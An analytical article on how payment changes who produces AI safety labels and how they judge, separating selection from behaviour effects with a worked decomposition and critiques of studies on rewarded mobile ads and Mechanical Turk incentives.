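# How pay changes who judges AI safety and how they judge: telling the two effects apart

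## What are the two ways in which pay can change safety judgements?

Developers train and test AI systems partly on human judgements. A safety judgement is a person's recorded verdict on an AI output or a whole system. It can be a label that marks an answer as harmful, a preference between two answers, or a report that the system failed. Some people earn an hourly wage for these judgements, others receive a fee per task, a bonus or the chance of a prize, and some are unpaid.

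Pay can change safety judgements in two ways. Higher pay may attract people who judge differently from those already doing the work, which is a selection effect. It may also lead people who would have done the work anyway to judge differently, which is a behaviour effect. Both effects influence the average judgement, so the average alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

### The people and their rewards

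A rater is paid to label or compare outputs that someone else has picked. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One of them, identified by the pseudonym Katya, first wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. That project collapsed within days, and she moved to grading conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the bot had followed instructions. She had lost her previous work to ChatGPT and was saving for a flat. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), such workers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees and poor prospects. There is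 no reason to expect them all to respond to a given pay rate in the same way.

An opt-in tester chooses to look for failures in an AI system. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 2,000 volunteers who attacked leading language models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, and outside experts rewarded with prestige, free model access or a possible job. Others work for money. OpenAI (2026) runs a public bounty for reports of safety and abuse risks, though Infosecurity Magazine notes that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions) earns nothing if it only produces rude language. OpenAI's narrower *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered 25,000 dollars for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions, with smaller awards at the company's discretion.

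The two groups, testers and raters, overlap somewhat. Gillespie and colleagues describe an early Anthropic project in which several hundred crowd workers both provoked a chatbot into bad behaviour and assessed the results, so they did a tester's task on terms similar to a rater's.

The form of the reward matters as well as its size. An hourly wage is the same whether a rater flags an answer or passes it, but a bounty depends on the verdict, since a tester who finds no failure earns nothing. Contracts that tie pay to some measure of quality fall between these two. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse two such contracts, a bonus scheme with two levels of pay and a linear scheme in which pay rises steadily with the rater's average score on checked samples.

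Advertised hourly rates for AI training work vary widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) gave a median of $50 on 5 December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150. Differences in skill explain only part of that spread. *The AI Training Rate Card*, also from AITraining.jobs, reports that for the same kind of work, in roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform usually advertises 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one. A developer who buys similar labels from two platforms may therefore be buying from two groups of workers on very different pay.

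People decide whether to join based on the advertised pay, but they decide how hard to work based on the realised pay, which is what they earn once they start. The two can differ. For example, US data workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* complain of unpaid training time and waiting for work, both of which push their effective hourly rate below the posted one.

### From a verdict to a model or a score

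Labels influence a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first assess a set of model answers, usually by giving a yes or no, ranking several answers, or writing comments (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The developer then uses these assessments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers no human has seen, and trains the language model to produce answers that score well. As Liu and colleagues point out, developers pool each rater's labels with those of many others before training. The reward model therefore learns from a mixture of people, and changing that mixture can change what it learns.

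Safety evaluations also use expert judgements, sometimes from very few people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how experts rated the model's help with hypothetical chemical and biological weapons. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third called it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. In a panel of that size, one person's decision to accept or decline the invitation can change the result.

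### Splitting a change in the average label

Let w stand for the reward. For each person, D(w) equals 1 if that person takes part at reward w and 0 if not. Y(w) is the judgement that person would record at reward w, say 1 for flagging an answer as harmful and 0 for letting it pass. Everyone has a Y(w) for every reward, including those at which they would not take part, but a developer sees only the judgements of people who take part.

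Who takes part also depends on the developer's screening. OpenAI screened candidates for *InstructGPT*, its 2022 project to train a language model on human feedback, using a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with the project's designers (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). D(w) therefore covers both a person's willingness to join at a given reward and the screening that follows. A higher wage could double the number of applicants without doubling the variety of people who pass.

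Now compare a low reward L with a high reward H. The average label at reward w is E[Y(w) | D(w) = 1], the mean judgement among people who take part at that reward. The change in the average splits into two pieces:

E[Y(H) | D(H) = 1] − E[Y(L) | D(L) = 1]

= { E[Y(H) | D(L) = 1] − E[Y(L) | D(L) = 1] } (behaviour effect)

\+ { E[Y(H) | D(H) = 1] − E[Y(H) | D(L) = 1] } (selection effect)

The behaviour effect compares the judgements of the same people, those who take part at low pay, under two rewards. The selection effect compares two groups of people at high pay. Both effects include the term E[Y(H) | D(L) = 1], which is how the low-pay group would judge at high pay. This term cancels when the effects are added, so the sum is exact and needs no assumption. However, ordinary records do not contain the term, because once pay has risen they do not show which participants would have stayed away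 at the old rate.

Labour economists have long made this kind of split. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied the Safelite Glass Corporation's move from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay per unit of output. Output rose by about 36%. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and some came from the firm keeping and hiring more productive people. Both effects raised output at Safelite, but with safety labels they can work in opposite directions, in which case the average may hardly change.

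Suppose, for example, that there are two types of rater, careful raters and reward-seekers. A rater's type is a lasting trait that affects both whether they join and how they judge. Careful raters take the job at either pay rate, while most reward-seekers take it only at the higher one. Everyone labels the same number of borderline answers.

| | Number at low pay | Share flagged at low pay | Number at high pay | Share flagged at high pay |
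|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 80 | 50% | 80 | 54% |
| Reward-seekers | 20 | 30% | 120 | 38% |
| All raters | 100 | 46% | 200 | 44.4% |

At low pay the average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46%. At high pay 100 more reward-seekers have joined, and the average is 0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 38 = 44.4%. Both types became stricter, but a developer who looked only at the bottom row would see a fall of 1.6 percentage points and might conclude that pay hardly matters, or that it makes people slightly more lenient.

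To separate the two effects, we first apply the high-pay flag rates to the original 100 people, which gives an average of 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 38 = 50.8%. Their original average was 46%, so the behaviour effect is +4.8 points. Adding the newcomers lowers the average from 50.8% to 44.4%, so the selection effect is −6.4 points. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a net change of −1.6 points.

None of this shows which average is closer to the truth. Many of these comparisons have no true label to check against, as Liu and colleagues stress, because people can legitimately disagree. The reward-seekers' move from 30% to 38% could also mean either more care or less. In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater who does not bother to read an answer picks a label at random. If the same held for flags, careless clicking would pull a 30% flag rate towards 50%.

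### Why the order changes the numbers

The calculation above changed behaviour first and then the group of people, but the reverse order is equally valid arithmetically. If the 100 newcomers join while everyone still judges as they would at low pay, the average falls to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38%, a selection effect of −8 points. If behaviour then changes in the enlarged group, the average rises to 44.4%, a behaviour effect of +6.4 points, so the total change is still −1.6 points.

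The order changes the answer only because the two types of rater respond to pay by different amounts. High pay raises flagging by 4 points among careful raters and by 8 points among reward-seekers, so the behaviour effect is larger in a crowd that is 60% reward-seekers than in one that is 20% reward-seekers. The two answers differ by 1.6 points, which is the rise in the reward-seekers' share (0.4) times their extra response (4 points).

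Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, argues for reporting this joint part separately. Here that gives +4.8 for behaviour, −8 for selection and +1.6 for the joint part. She compares it to instant coffee, which takes both powder and water, so crediting the pleasure to whichever went into the cup last is arbitrary. Adding the joint part to one factor's effect can reverse the sign of that effect, as it did for Romania between 1977 and 1992 in her census data on how often partners have the same level of education.

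For pay and safety judgements, there is still a reason to prefer the first order. It requires estimating how people who already work at low pay would judge after a raise, and such a raise could happen. The reverse order requires estimating how newcomers would have judged at a wage too low to attract them. Those judgements can be defined, but no one could hire those people at that wage. A study's figures are hard to interpret unless it states which order it used.

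### What the cause means for the remedy

Suppose the developer in the example wants to undo the drop from 46% to 44.4%. If the cause is selection, the developer can restore the old mix of people by advertising elsewhere, screening differently, or reweighting the labels. Counting each reward-seeker's label as one sixth of a careful rater's would restore the 80:20 mix. The average would then be 50.8%, because reweighting removes the effect of the newcomers but not the behaviour effect.

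If the cause is behaviour, the remedy is a different contract, such as a new bonus rule or new quality checks. A contract that made all 200 people judge as they would at low pay, without driving any of them away, would take the average to 38%, which is further from 46% than the developer's starting average. Each remedy corrects only one of two opposing effects, so neither brings the average to 46%. A developer who sees a change of only 1.6 points and does nothing would make an even larger mistake, because both the people doing the labelling and the way they judge have changed.

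Research on rater incentives tends to focus on the contract. Liu and colleagues offer a theory of the behaviour effect, treating low-quality labelling as a moral hazard problem in which the rater chooses how much care to take, the company cannot see the choice, and the contract has to make care worthwhile. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) goes further towards mixing the two effects, using one hidden parameter for both lasting differences in raters' commitment and the effort each rater chooses in response to pay. This may be a reasonable simplification for setting a payment rule. But a low value could mean that the rater would be careless under any contract, or that this contract gives them no reason to be careful, and the first case calls for different hiring.

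### When the type is hidden

The example was easy because the table listed each rater's type. When traits are observed, the standard tool is the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) presents it as splitting a difference in means into a part due to people's traits and a part due to different outcomes among people with the same traits. A real dataset may record a rater's country, education and hours, but it will rarely record how strongly the person seeks rewards.

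A propensity score is the probability that a person takes part, given the traits a researcher has recorded. Comparing people with equal scores, or weighting them by their scores, corrects for selection on those traits, but not for selection on an unrecorded trait that also affects the judgements.

An instrument changes who takes part and is assumed to affect the outcome only through that change, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. *Labour by Design* (2022) gives the example of the US draft lottery, whose numbers changed who served in the military and so let researchers estimate how service affected later earnings. Pay violates the exclusion restriction whenever it has a behaviour effect, because it then also changes the labels given by people who would have taken part anyway.

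Monotonicity is the assumption that a higher reward never makes anyone drop out. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) gives a more general form, in which an instrument can leave some people's behaviour unchanged but must shift everyone else's in the same direction. The assumption holds in the example because all 80 careful raters stayed and the higher pay only added newcomers. If some of the 80 had left because they disliked the new terms, the selection effect would have reflected both people leaving and people joining.

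In *Incentivized Advertising*, Chiong, Chen and Yang (2017) encountered the same hidden trait, reward-seeking, among mobile game players who could watch advertisements for rewards. They looked for an instrumental variable because propensity scores would have been enough only if the data had captured that trait.

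## How did the study of rewarded advertisements separate the two effects?

Chiong, Chen and Yang asked whether a reward for watching an advertisement changes what players do next, or only brings in players who would have acted differently anyway. Their 2017 study covers one mobile game in May 2016. The game showed 365,847 video ads to 143,280 users, and 69% of those showings carried a reward. Players clicked on 49,179 of the showings (about 13.4%), and 1,067 of those clicks (about 2.2%) led to an install of the advertised app.

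*Understanding the Effect of Incentivized Advertising on the Conversion Funnel* (Chiong, Yang and Chen, 2020), a later version of the study with more data, describes how such ads usually work. A player who gets stuck may be offered extra lives for watching a video ad, as an alternative to buying items with real money. The player cannot skip the video and receives the reward automatically when it ends. The player can then return to the game or click through to the app store, and there either install the advertised app or leave. Clicking and installing earn nothing extra. The reward is therefore more like a rater's flat fee than a tester's bounty, because it is given for attention and does not depend on the decision that follows.

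Game publishers decided which players to offer a reward for watching, and those players chose whether to accept, so the rewards were not assigned at random. Simply comparing rewarded and unrewarded showings therefore mixes the two effects.

### Three equations for one ad

The model takes each showing through three yes-or-no steps:

Rewarded = 1 if Z·g + e₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Click = 1 if a·Rewarded + X·b + e₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

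Install = 1 if Click = 1 and c·Rewarded + X·h + e₃ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

X stands for what the ad platform recorded, such as the device's language and operating system. Z contains the variables that predict who gets a rewarded ad, including an instrument. The authors estimate the weights g, b and h. Each error term e covers everything relevant that the platform did not record.

The behaviour effects are a and c. If a is negative, a reward makes the same player, watching the same ad, less likely to click. If c is positive, a reward makes a player who has clicked more likely to install. In the 2017 version, these effects can differ by language.

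The errors capture selection. A player with a high e₁ opens rewarded ads more readily than their recorded traits would suggest, and the hidden reward-seeking players are in this group. If these players also tend to have low e₂ and e₃, they click and install less than other players with the same recorded traits, with or without a reward.

Suppose that, without a reward, 0.2% of ad showings to reward-seekers lead to an install, compared with 0.4% for everyone else, and that a reward adds 0.1 percentage points for both groups. If only reward-seekers watch rewarded ads, the platform will see an install rate of 0.3% with a reward and 0.4% without. The reward will appear to lower the install rate, although it raises the rate in both groups. To recover the true effect, the model has to estimate how e₁ relates to the other two errors.

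### Linking the hidden parts with a copula

A copula is a function that joins several probability distributions into one joint distribution. Its inputs are ranks, and an error larger than 80% of its possible values has rank u = 0.8. The copula C(u₁, u₂, u₃) gives the probability that all three errors fall below the ranks u₁, u₂ and u₃. A researcher can therefore choose the distribution of each error separately from how the errors move together.

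The 2017 version uses the Clayton copula, which for three errors is

C(u₁, u₂, u₃) = (u₁^(−θ) + u₂^(−θ) + u₃^(−θ) − 2)^(−1/θ),

with the value set to zero wherever the bracket turns negative. The parameter θ measures dependence. As θ approaches zero the errors become independent, and below zero they tend to move in opposite directions.

Chiong, Chen and Yang estimated θ at −0.353, which the Clayton formula τ = θ/(θ + 2) converts to a Kendall's tau of −0.214. This means that if two showings are picked at random, the one with the higher first error also has the higher second error about 39% of the time, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Players who are unusually keen on rewarded ads are therefore somewhat less likely to click or install than their recorded traits suggest.

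The model uses a single parameter, θ, for all three pairs of errors. It has to link reward-seeking to clicking and to installing, but sharing θ also forces a negative link of the same strength between clicking and installing. A player who is curious about new games would plausibly do more of both, although a careless tapper may click often and install rarely. A single parameter cannot give a positive link for one pair and a negative link for the others.

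### Device volume as the instrument

This kind of error correlation is hard to estimate without an instrument, so the 2017 version uses the volume setting on the player's device when the ad appears.

The authors treat device volume as "plausibly exogenous", a weaker claim than the usual exclusion restriction. They allow volume to affect the outcomes directly but start from a prior belief that this effect is very close to zero. Their Bayesian estimation combines prior beliefs about every parameter with the likelihood of the observed clicks and installs. The resulting posterior distribution shows how plausible each parameter value is, given the priors and the data.

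The data on clicks and installs can do little to correct this prior. If players with the sound up click more often, either the sound affects clicking directly or volume is a sign of some hidden trait. The prior puts the direct effect near zero, which largely rules out the first explanation before the estimation starts.

Device volume looks like a poor instrument. A video ad with sound is a different experience from a silent one, and volume predicted clicks in the 2017 data. In the later version, Chiong and colleagues no longer use volume as the instrument and include it in all three equations. Going from silent to full volume is associated with a change in log-odds of −0.20 for watching a rewarded ad, +0.99 for clicking, and −0.63 for installing after a click. The second change multiplies the odds of a click by about 2.7. Volume is almost five times as strongly related to clicking as to watching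 a rewarded ad, and a good instrument would show the opposite pattern. The later version uses a different and broader sample of games, but its results leave the near-zero prior with very little support.

### What the 2017 version found

Rewards lowered the chance of a click for most language groups and raised the chance of an install after a click. The second effect was larger, so across all showings a reward raised the probability of an install by 0.000795, or 27% of the base of 0.00292. The rise was 13% on devices set to Russian and 47% on devices set to Chinese.

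This is close to the behaviour effect defined earlier, but it averages over all showings, including those to players who watch only because of the reward. The earlier definition covered only people who would take part at the lower reward. Players who turn down a rewarded ad may still see unrewarded ones, so the platform can observe their clicks too, whereas a rater who turns down a job leaves no labels.

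The effect on installs after a click should also be interpreted carefully, because the reward changes who clicks. Suppose 100 players click without a reward and 10 of them install. With a reward, 30 idle clickers go straight back to their game instead of clicking, and the same 10 players install. The install rate after a click rises from 10% to about 14%, although no player has changed their mind about installing. The model is meant to account for this second round of selection through the link between e₂ and e₃, which the shared θ fixes by assumption.

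### A correction in the wrong direction

Chiong, Chen and Yang also estimated the effect with propensity scores, which correct only for recorded traits. This estimate was 0.00187, or 64% of the base rate, more than twice the full model's 0.000795. Ignoring selection on unrecorded traits therefore seems to make the reward look more effective than it is.

But the paper's own θ implies the reverse. If reward-seekers are less likely to install than other players with the same recorded characteristics, a comparison that ignores this should understate the reward's effect, as in the example with 0.3% and 0.4%. Correcting for it should raise the estimate above 0.00187, but the estimate fell.

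Adverse selection, meaning that rewards attract players who are less interested in the ads, cannot explain this drop. Other differences between the two methods, beyond their treatment of hidden traits, might explain it. The full model splits installing into two steps, assumes a particular distribution for the errors, adds a prior about device volume and links clicking negatively to installing. A fair check would re-estimate the full model with θ set to zero and everything else unchanged. The gap between 0.00187 and 0.000795 comes from two methods that differ in all these ways, so it does not measure the size of the selection effect.

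### An install rate that does not fit

A more basic problem is that the published coefficients don't match the observed install rate. The constant in the 2017 install equation is −0.199, which the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts to a probability of 45%. The model's estimates imply that roughly 45% to 48% of clicks should lead to an install, but the observed rate is 2.2%.

That calculation leaves out the copula, which lowers the predicted install rate after a click because people who click tend to have a low e₃. But with θ at −0.353 and a click rate of 13.4%, the Clayton formula lowers it only to about a third, which is still about fifteen times the observed 2.2%. Without the copula, the constant and the other terms would have to add up to about −3.8 to give a rate of 2.2%.

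The headline effect does not fit these coefficients either. If 13.4% of showings led to a click and a third of those clicks to an install, players would install after more than 4% of all showings. An effect of 0.000795 would then be a rise of less than 2%, not 27%. The authors may have rescaled the recorded traits before estimation, or the published constant may be a misprint. Either would be an innocent explanation, but the published coefficients and the 27% do not come from the same set of predictions, and the estimate of 0.000795 deserves much less trust than its three significant figures suggest.

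### A second attempt with a different instrument

The 2020 version keeps the three equations and replaces almost everything else.

| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ad showings | 365,847 in one game | 948,963 across 549 games |
| Share with a reward | 69% | 38% |
| Clicks per 100 showings | 13.4 | 5.8 |
| Installs per 100 clicks | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| Instrument | Device volume | Payment per install |
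| Copula | Clayton | Frank |
| Kendall's tau | −0.214 | −0.0525 |

The new instrument is the amount an advertiser pays the publisher if the player installs the app. Publishers believed that rewarded ads worked better, so they aimed these ads at players who would bring in more money. Chiong and colleagues argue that the amount should not influence whether a player clicks or installs, because the player never sees it.

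This is a better instrument than device volume, but the argument for it is incomplete. Because players don't see the price, it can't affect installs directly, but it could still be correlated with something that does. Advertisers bid more for players they think are valuable, and a game whose advertiser can afford high bids may be a better game. In either case, the payment would be related to installs for reasons other than rewards.

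Before fitting this model, the authors matched rewarded showings to unrewarded ones with similar recorded traits, which dropped about a fifth of the showings. In the matched sample, a reward lowered the click rate by 28% and raised the overall install rate by 18%. In the full model, which also allows for unrecorded traits, a reward lowered the log-odds of clicking by 0.31 and raised the log-odds of installing after a click by 0.42.

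The second attempt's results, unlike the first's, are consistent with its account of selection, so the sign puzzle disappears. The matched estimates come from a probit model, which uses a different scale, but converting them gives roughly −0.44 for clicking and +0.3 for installing. Allowing for hidden selection raises both numbers, as expected under negative dependence.

The much weaker dependence in 2020 is harder to interpret. Chiong and colleagues chose the Frank copula partly because its parameter can produce any rank correlation, but this is true only with two errors. Three errors cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, because if reward-seeking is negatively correlated with clicking, and clicking with installing, then reward-seeking and installing will tend to be positively correlated. Below θ = −0.69 the three-error Frank formula stops giving valid probabilities,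 and at that limit Kendall's tau is only about −0.077, so the new model cannot produce the earlier estimate of −0.214. The drop to −0.0525 may reflect the new data, but the change of copula would have forced most of it whatever the data showed. For comparison, the three-error Clayton copula allows a tau as low as −0.33.

The estimation also has two problems. The first is in the likelihood formula. When a player does not click, nobody learns whether they would have installed the app, so e₃ could take any value. But the formula in the paper's appendix for the probability of a showing without a click also requires e₃ to be too low for an install. Suppose 5% of players click, 8% would install if they clicked, and the errors are independent. The correct probability of no click is 95%, but the appendix formula gives 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes then add up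 to 92.4%, not 100%. This error favours parameters that make installs look rare. The derivation does not show whether the authors' code contains the same error.

The other problem is the reported uncertainty. Almost every parameter in the model has a posterior standard deviation of 0.025, but real data do not inform every parameter equally well. In the matched probit for installs after a click, the standard error is 0.140 for the constant and 0.002 for ad length, yet in the copula model both are 0.025. The sampling algorithm explores the posterior in small random steps, and these uniform standard deviations may reflect the steps more than the evidence. The point estimates could still be sensible, but the claims of statistical significance need a better basis.

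### Following the same player

Both versions of the model involve hidden traits, but the 2020 likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate showings as if each showing came from a new person. A lasting trait, such as a steady taste for rewards, should appear repeatedly in a player's behavior, yet the likelihood has no term linking two ads seen by the same player.

In a separate analysis in the 2020 version, Chiong and colleagues compared how the same 9,206 users behaved in games with rewarded ads and in games without them. This removes the effect of any trait that stays the same across games, whether or not the platform recorded it, and requires no copula or instrument. It does assume that the two groups of games would have produced similar behaviour without the rewards, which is a strong assumption if the games that adopted rewards differ in audience or design.

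The click rate was 5.7 percentage points lower for rewarded ads, which supports the negative effect on clicks. For installs, the estimate was −0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6, which is larger than the main sample's entire install rate of about 0.5%. An 18% rise in that rate would be about 0.1 percentage points, too small for this analysis to detect, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the positive effect on installs.

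### Why do rewarded players click less?

In the 2017 version, Chiong, Chen and Yang attributed the drop in clicks to an aversion to delay, since a player who clicks leaves the game for the app store and has to wait to use the reward. They inferred this aversion from their estimates of which groups' clicks fell, without measuring the players' patience. The gap between Russian-language and Chinese-language devices might reflect patience, but it might equally reflect the ads on offer in each language, the quality of the phones, or what else the players could install.

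The 2020 version calls the same idea "temptation" and tests it in two ways, the first of which uses the length of the ad. The longer the ad, the more a reward reduced clicks, and for ads shorter than about 8 seconds the reward seemed to increase them. That threshold is far from most of the data, since the average ad lasted 27 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. Ad length is also a questionable test of temptation, because players decide whether to click after the video has ended. By then they have finished waiting, and a visit to the app store delays the reward by the same amount whether the ad lasted 10 seconds or 30. Longer ads might simply leave players bored and keen to get back to their game.

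The second test relies on differences in how much players value the reward. The authors reasoned that players who spend more on in-game items value free ones less, so the reward should tempt them less. The main data did not include spending, so they predicted it from language, country and device, using a model that explained only 0.5% of the variation in spending among another group of users. As they expected, rewards reduced clicks less among predicted big spenders. But this test in effect compares countries and devices, and one could just as well argue that people who pay for in-game items value them more.

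Chiong and colleagues suggest that rewards increased installs by making ads less annoying. They expected this to matter most on small screens, and found that rewards raised installs more on devices with fewer pixels and lowered them on devices with more than 2.78 million. Pixel count is an imperfect measure of screen size, because a phone with a sharp screen can have more pixels than an old tablet.

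The authors use the same result against a rival explanation, that rewards make players pay closer attention. Under this explanation, attentive players already know after the video whether the app is worth a look, so they stop clicking idly and a larger share of clicks end in an install. The authors argue that rewards should then work better on large screens, where ads are easier to see. The result counts somewhat against the explanation, but someone could reply that attention matters most when the picture is small. The distinction would matter for safety judgements too, because a developer who pays raters wants them to pay closer attention, not hurry to collect the reward.

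### When the whole crowd changes

One game in the 2020 data switched to rewarded ads on day 12 of the observation period, which lets researchers examine both effects together. Its installs rose from 1.96 to 4.24 per 1,000 showings. In games that never offered rewards, installs fell only slightly, from 2.77 to 2.65. After adjusting for that change and for users' traits, Chiong and colleagues estimate that the switch added 2.29 installs per 1,000 showings, a rise of 116%, and $3.10 of revenue.

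This estimate deliberately includes selection, because a publisher earns money from whoever turns up. It is far larger than the 18% rise in the matched sample. If that 18% also applied to this game, the behaviour effect would account for about 0.35 of the extra 2.29 installs, and selection for the remaining 1.94, or 85%. This is a rough illustration, since the 18% comes from other games and the reward may have worked differently here. Still, it suggests that rewards brought in an audience more inclined to install, which is also the paper's conclusion.

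That is compatible with a model in which reward-seekers install less, because the model compares players with the same recorded traits, while the game's new audience could differ in those traits too. A reward can attract people who are more likely to install overall, yet among people with the same recorded traits, attract those who are slightly less likely to. A study that reports only selection on unrecorded traits could therefore get the sign of the whole selection effect wrong.

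This game also showed about four times as many ads, up from 8,951 to 36,554 a day. Chiong and colleagues call this clear evidence that users select themselves into watching. But the figures count ads rather than people, so the same players may have watched four times as many. And because only one game made the switch, any other change to that game around day 12 would look like an effect of rewards.

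### Later studies of rewarded ads

Later research moved towards experiments, but the large figures still come from ordinary business records. WARC, a marketing information service, describes a Korean study of more than 1.4 million records of purchases and app use. After receiving free items through rewarded ads, more than 17% of users bought items in the game, compared with 2.75% of users who were not offered free items. These figures measure spending in the game, not interest in the advertised product. The free items may have made users want more, or keen players may be more likely both to watch the ads and to buy items. Because users were not randomly assigned, both explanations probably contribute to the sixfold gap.

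*Effects of the Types and Contents of Video Advertisements in Mobile Games*, published in *NTU Management Review*, reports experiments run in two quiz games. The researchers had a developer build the games and released them on Google's app store in 2018. The first experiment, with 173 valid participants, compared ads that offered a reward with ads that only asked permission to play, and measured whether players agreed to watch. The second, with 561, added ads that interrupt the game without asking, and measured curiosity, attitudes to the advertised product and intention to download it.

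Varying the type of ad from player to player removes the publisher's targeting, which the studies by Chiong and his co-authors had to model, but players still choose whether to watch the video in the rewarded and permission conditions. Those who watch a rewarded ad may therefore still differ from those who watch an unrewarded one. Players also chose whether to answer the final questionnaire, which offered a raffle as a reward, so selection occurs a second time there. The sample was also too small to compare installs across the nine combinations of ad type and content. At the install rate of 0.5% per showing in the 2020 platform data, 561 players seeing one ad each would produce about three installs.

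## Does the reward change who turns up to judge?

To find out whom a reward attracts, a researcher also needs to know something about the people who don't take part. In *You Get Who You Pay for*, Hsieh and Kocielnik (2016) first paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to answer questions about their values and background. They then invited the same workers to a second, optional task, so they knew the values of those who declined as well as those who joined.

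In the second task, which was brainstorming, workers had to list five unusual uses for an everyday object and could add up to five more. The researchers counted the extra ideas as a measure of voluntary effort. Nobody judged an AI system, so the results bear on safety judgements only by analogy. The task is more like an opt-in tester's decision whether to keep looking for failures than a rater's choice between two answers.

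### Choosing between rewards

In the first experiment, workers agreed to take part before they saw the rewards. Half then chose between a fixed $0.25 and a 1-in-100 chance of $25, and the other half chose between $0.25 for themselves and $0.25 for a charity. Among those who finished, 30 of 83 took the lottery and 27 of 82 took the donation.

The workers' choices followed their values, measured with a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Its "openness to change" scale combines self-direction (a liking for independent thought) with stimulation (a liking for novelty and risk). Lottery choosers averaged 0.35 on this scale, and people who preferred the fixed payment to the lottery averaged −0.05. On "self-transcendence", or concern for other people's welfare, donors scored 1.06, compared with 0.44 for those who kept the money.

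Lottery choosers also worked harder, with 1.53 extra ideas on average against 0.70. Hsieh and Kocielnik had predicted this, reasoning that a lottery appeals to open people, who enjoy creative tasks. But their estimates show that openness explains little of the gap. Lottery choosers had 2.19 times as many extra ideas on average, and still 2.06 times as many after the model adjusts for openness, age and gender. Most of the gap must come from traits the model left out, or from the lottery itself making people try harder.

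Within the openness scale, stimulation predicted who took the lottery, but it was mostly self-direction that predicted who wrote more ideas.

This experiment can't separate selection from behaviour, because everyone who chose the lottery also worked under that reward. It also provides little evidence about turnout. Only ten people left after seeing the rewards, so it mainly shows which reward people prefer once they have decided to work.

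### Offering one reward at random

In the second experiment, Hsieh and Kocielnik fixed the turnout problem by randomly offering each of 817 new workers one of seven deals, which they could accept or decline. The task was the same, with a brick as the object. Of these workers, 392 finished, about 56 per deal.

| Offer | Extra ideas per finisher, relative to no reward |
|---|---|
| No reward | 1.00 |
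| $0.05 | 0.78 |
| $0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1-in-100 chance of $5 | 1.02 |
| 1-in-100 chance of $25 | 1.23 |
| $0.05 to charity | 0.98 |
| $0.25 to charity | 0.50 |

Only the ratios of 0.63 and 0.50 differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain.

Fixed payments attracted the most people, followed by lotteries and then donations. Raising the fixed payment from $0.05 to $0.25 multiplied the odds of taking part by 1.88, but the same increase in the donation had no effect. Both donation groups had lower turnout than the group that was offered nothing. If that gap is real, some people will do a task for free but not for a donation, which contradicts the monotonicity assumption. But the groups were small, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

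Values again predicted who took part. Each extra point of self-transcendence multiplied the odds of taking part by 1.68 when the reward was a donation and by 1.34 when there was no reward. Each extra point of openness multiplied the odds by 1.40 when the reward was a lottery. The authors say both results support their predictions.

The donation result is the more convincing of the two. Openness mattered about as much under fixed pay (1.32) as under the lottery, and it mattered most with no reward (1.58), presumably because brainstorming appeals to open people anyway. So the lottery seems to have attracted roughly the same people as the task does by itself. The donation changed the mix more, since openness hardly mattered there (1.04) and concern for others mattered most.

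All of these people were already on a paid marketplace and had accepted a $1 survey. The unpaid group was therefore made up of paid workers who agreed to do one task for free, and they may be quite different from people who volunteer to test AI systems.

### What the figure of 0.63 contains

Workers who finished for $0.25 produced 0.63 times as many extra ideas as workers who finished for nothing. This gap may reflect differences in who finished rather than an effect of pay on effort. Random assignment made the groups alike only at the moment of the offer, and the researchers could count ideas only from people who accepted and finished.

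Two explanations fit the number. In a pure selection effect, the payment brings in people who want the quarter and stop at the required five ideas, while everyone who would have worked for free works as hard as before. In a pure behaviour effect, the same people turn up in both groups, but those who would have written eight ideas for fun treat the paid task as a job and stop at five. The truth could be any mixture of the two, including one in which they work in opposite directions.

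Suppose 40 out of 100 workers finish for free and write two extra ideas each, making 80 in all. If pay puts nobody off and changes nobody's behaviour, those 40 still write 80 extra ideas when paid $0.25, and only newcomers can lower the average. For it to fall to 1.26, which is 0.63 times two, there would have to be about 63 finishers. Pay would therefore have to bring in about 23 newcomers who write no extra ideas, or more if some of them do.

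Selection of this kind can fully explain the 0.63 only if pay raised turnout by at least 59%. Across all seven offers, 48% of workers finished, so a rise that steep is possible but would be surprising, especially if the explanation also requires every newcomer to stop at five. Some of the drop probably came from people who would have taken part anyway.

The donation figure of 0.50 supports the same conclusion. Fewer people took part than with no reward, so an influx of less diligent people can't explain it. Suppose the donation put off 4 of the 40 people in the example and the other 36 worked as before. For the average to halve, those 36 must have written only 36 of the original 80 extra ideas. The 4 who left would then have written the other 44, or 11 each, but the limit was five. Unless many people dropped out and others replaced them, the donation must have reduced effort.

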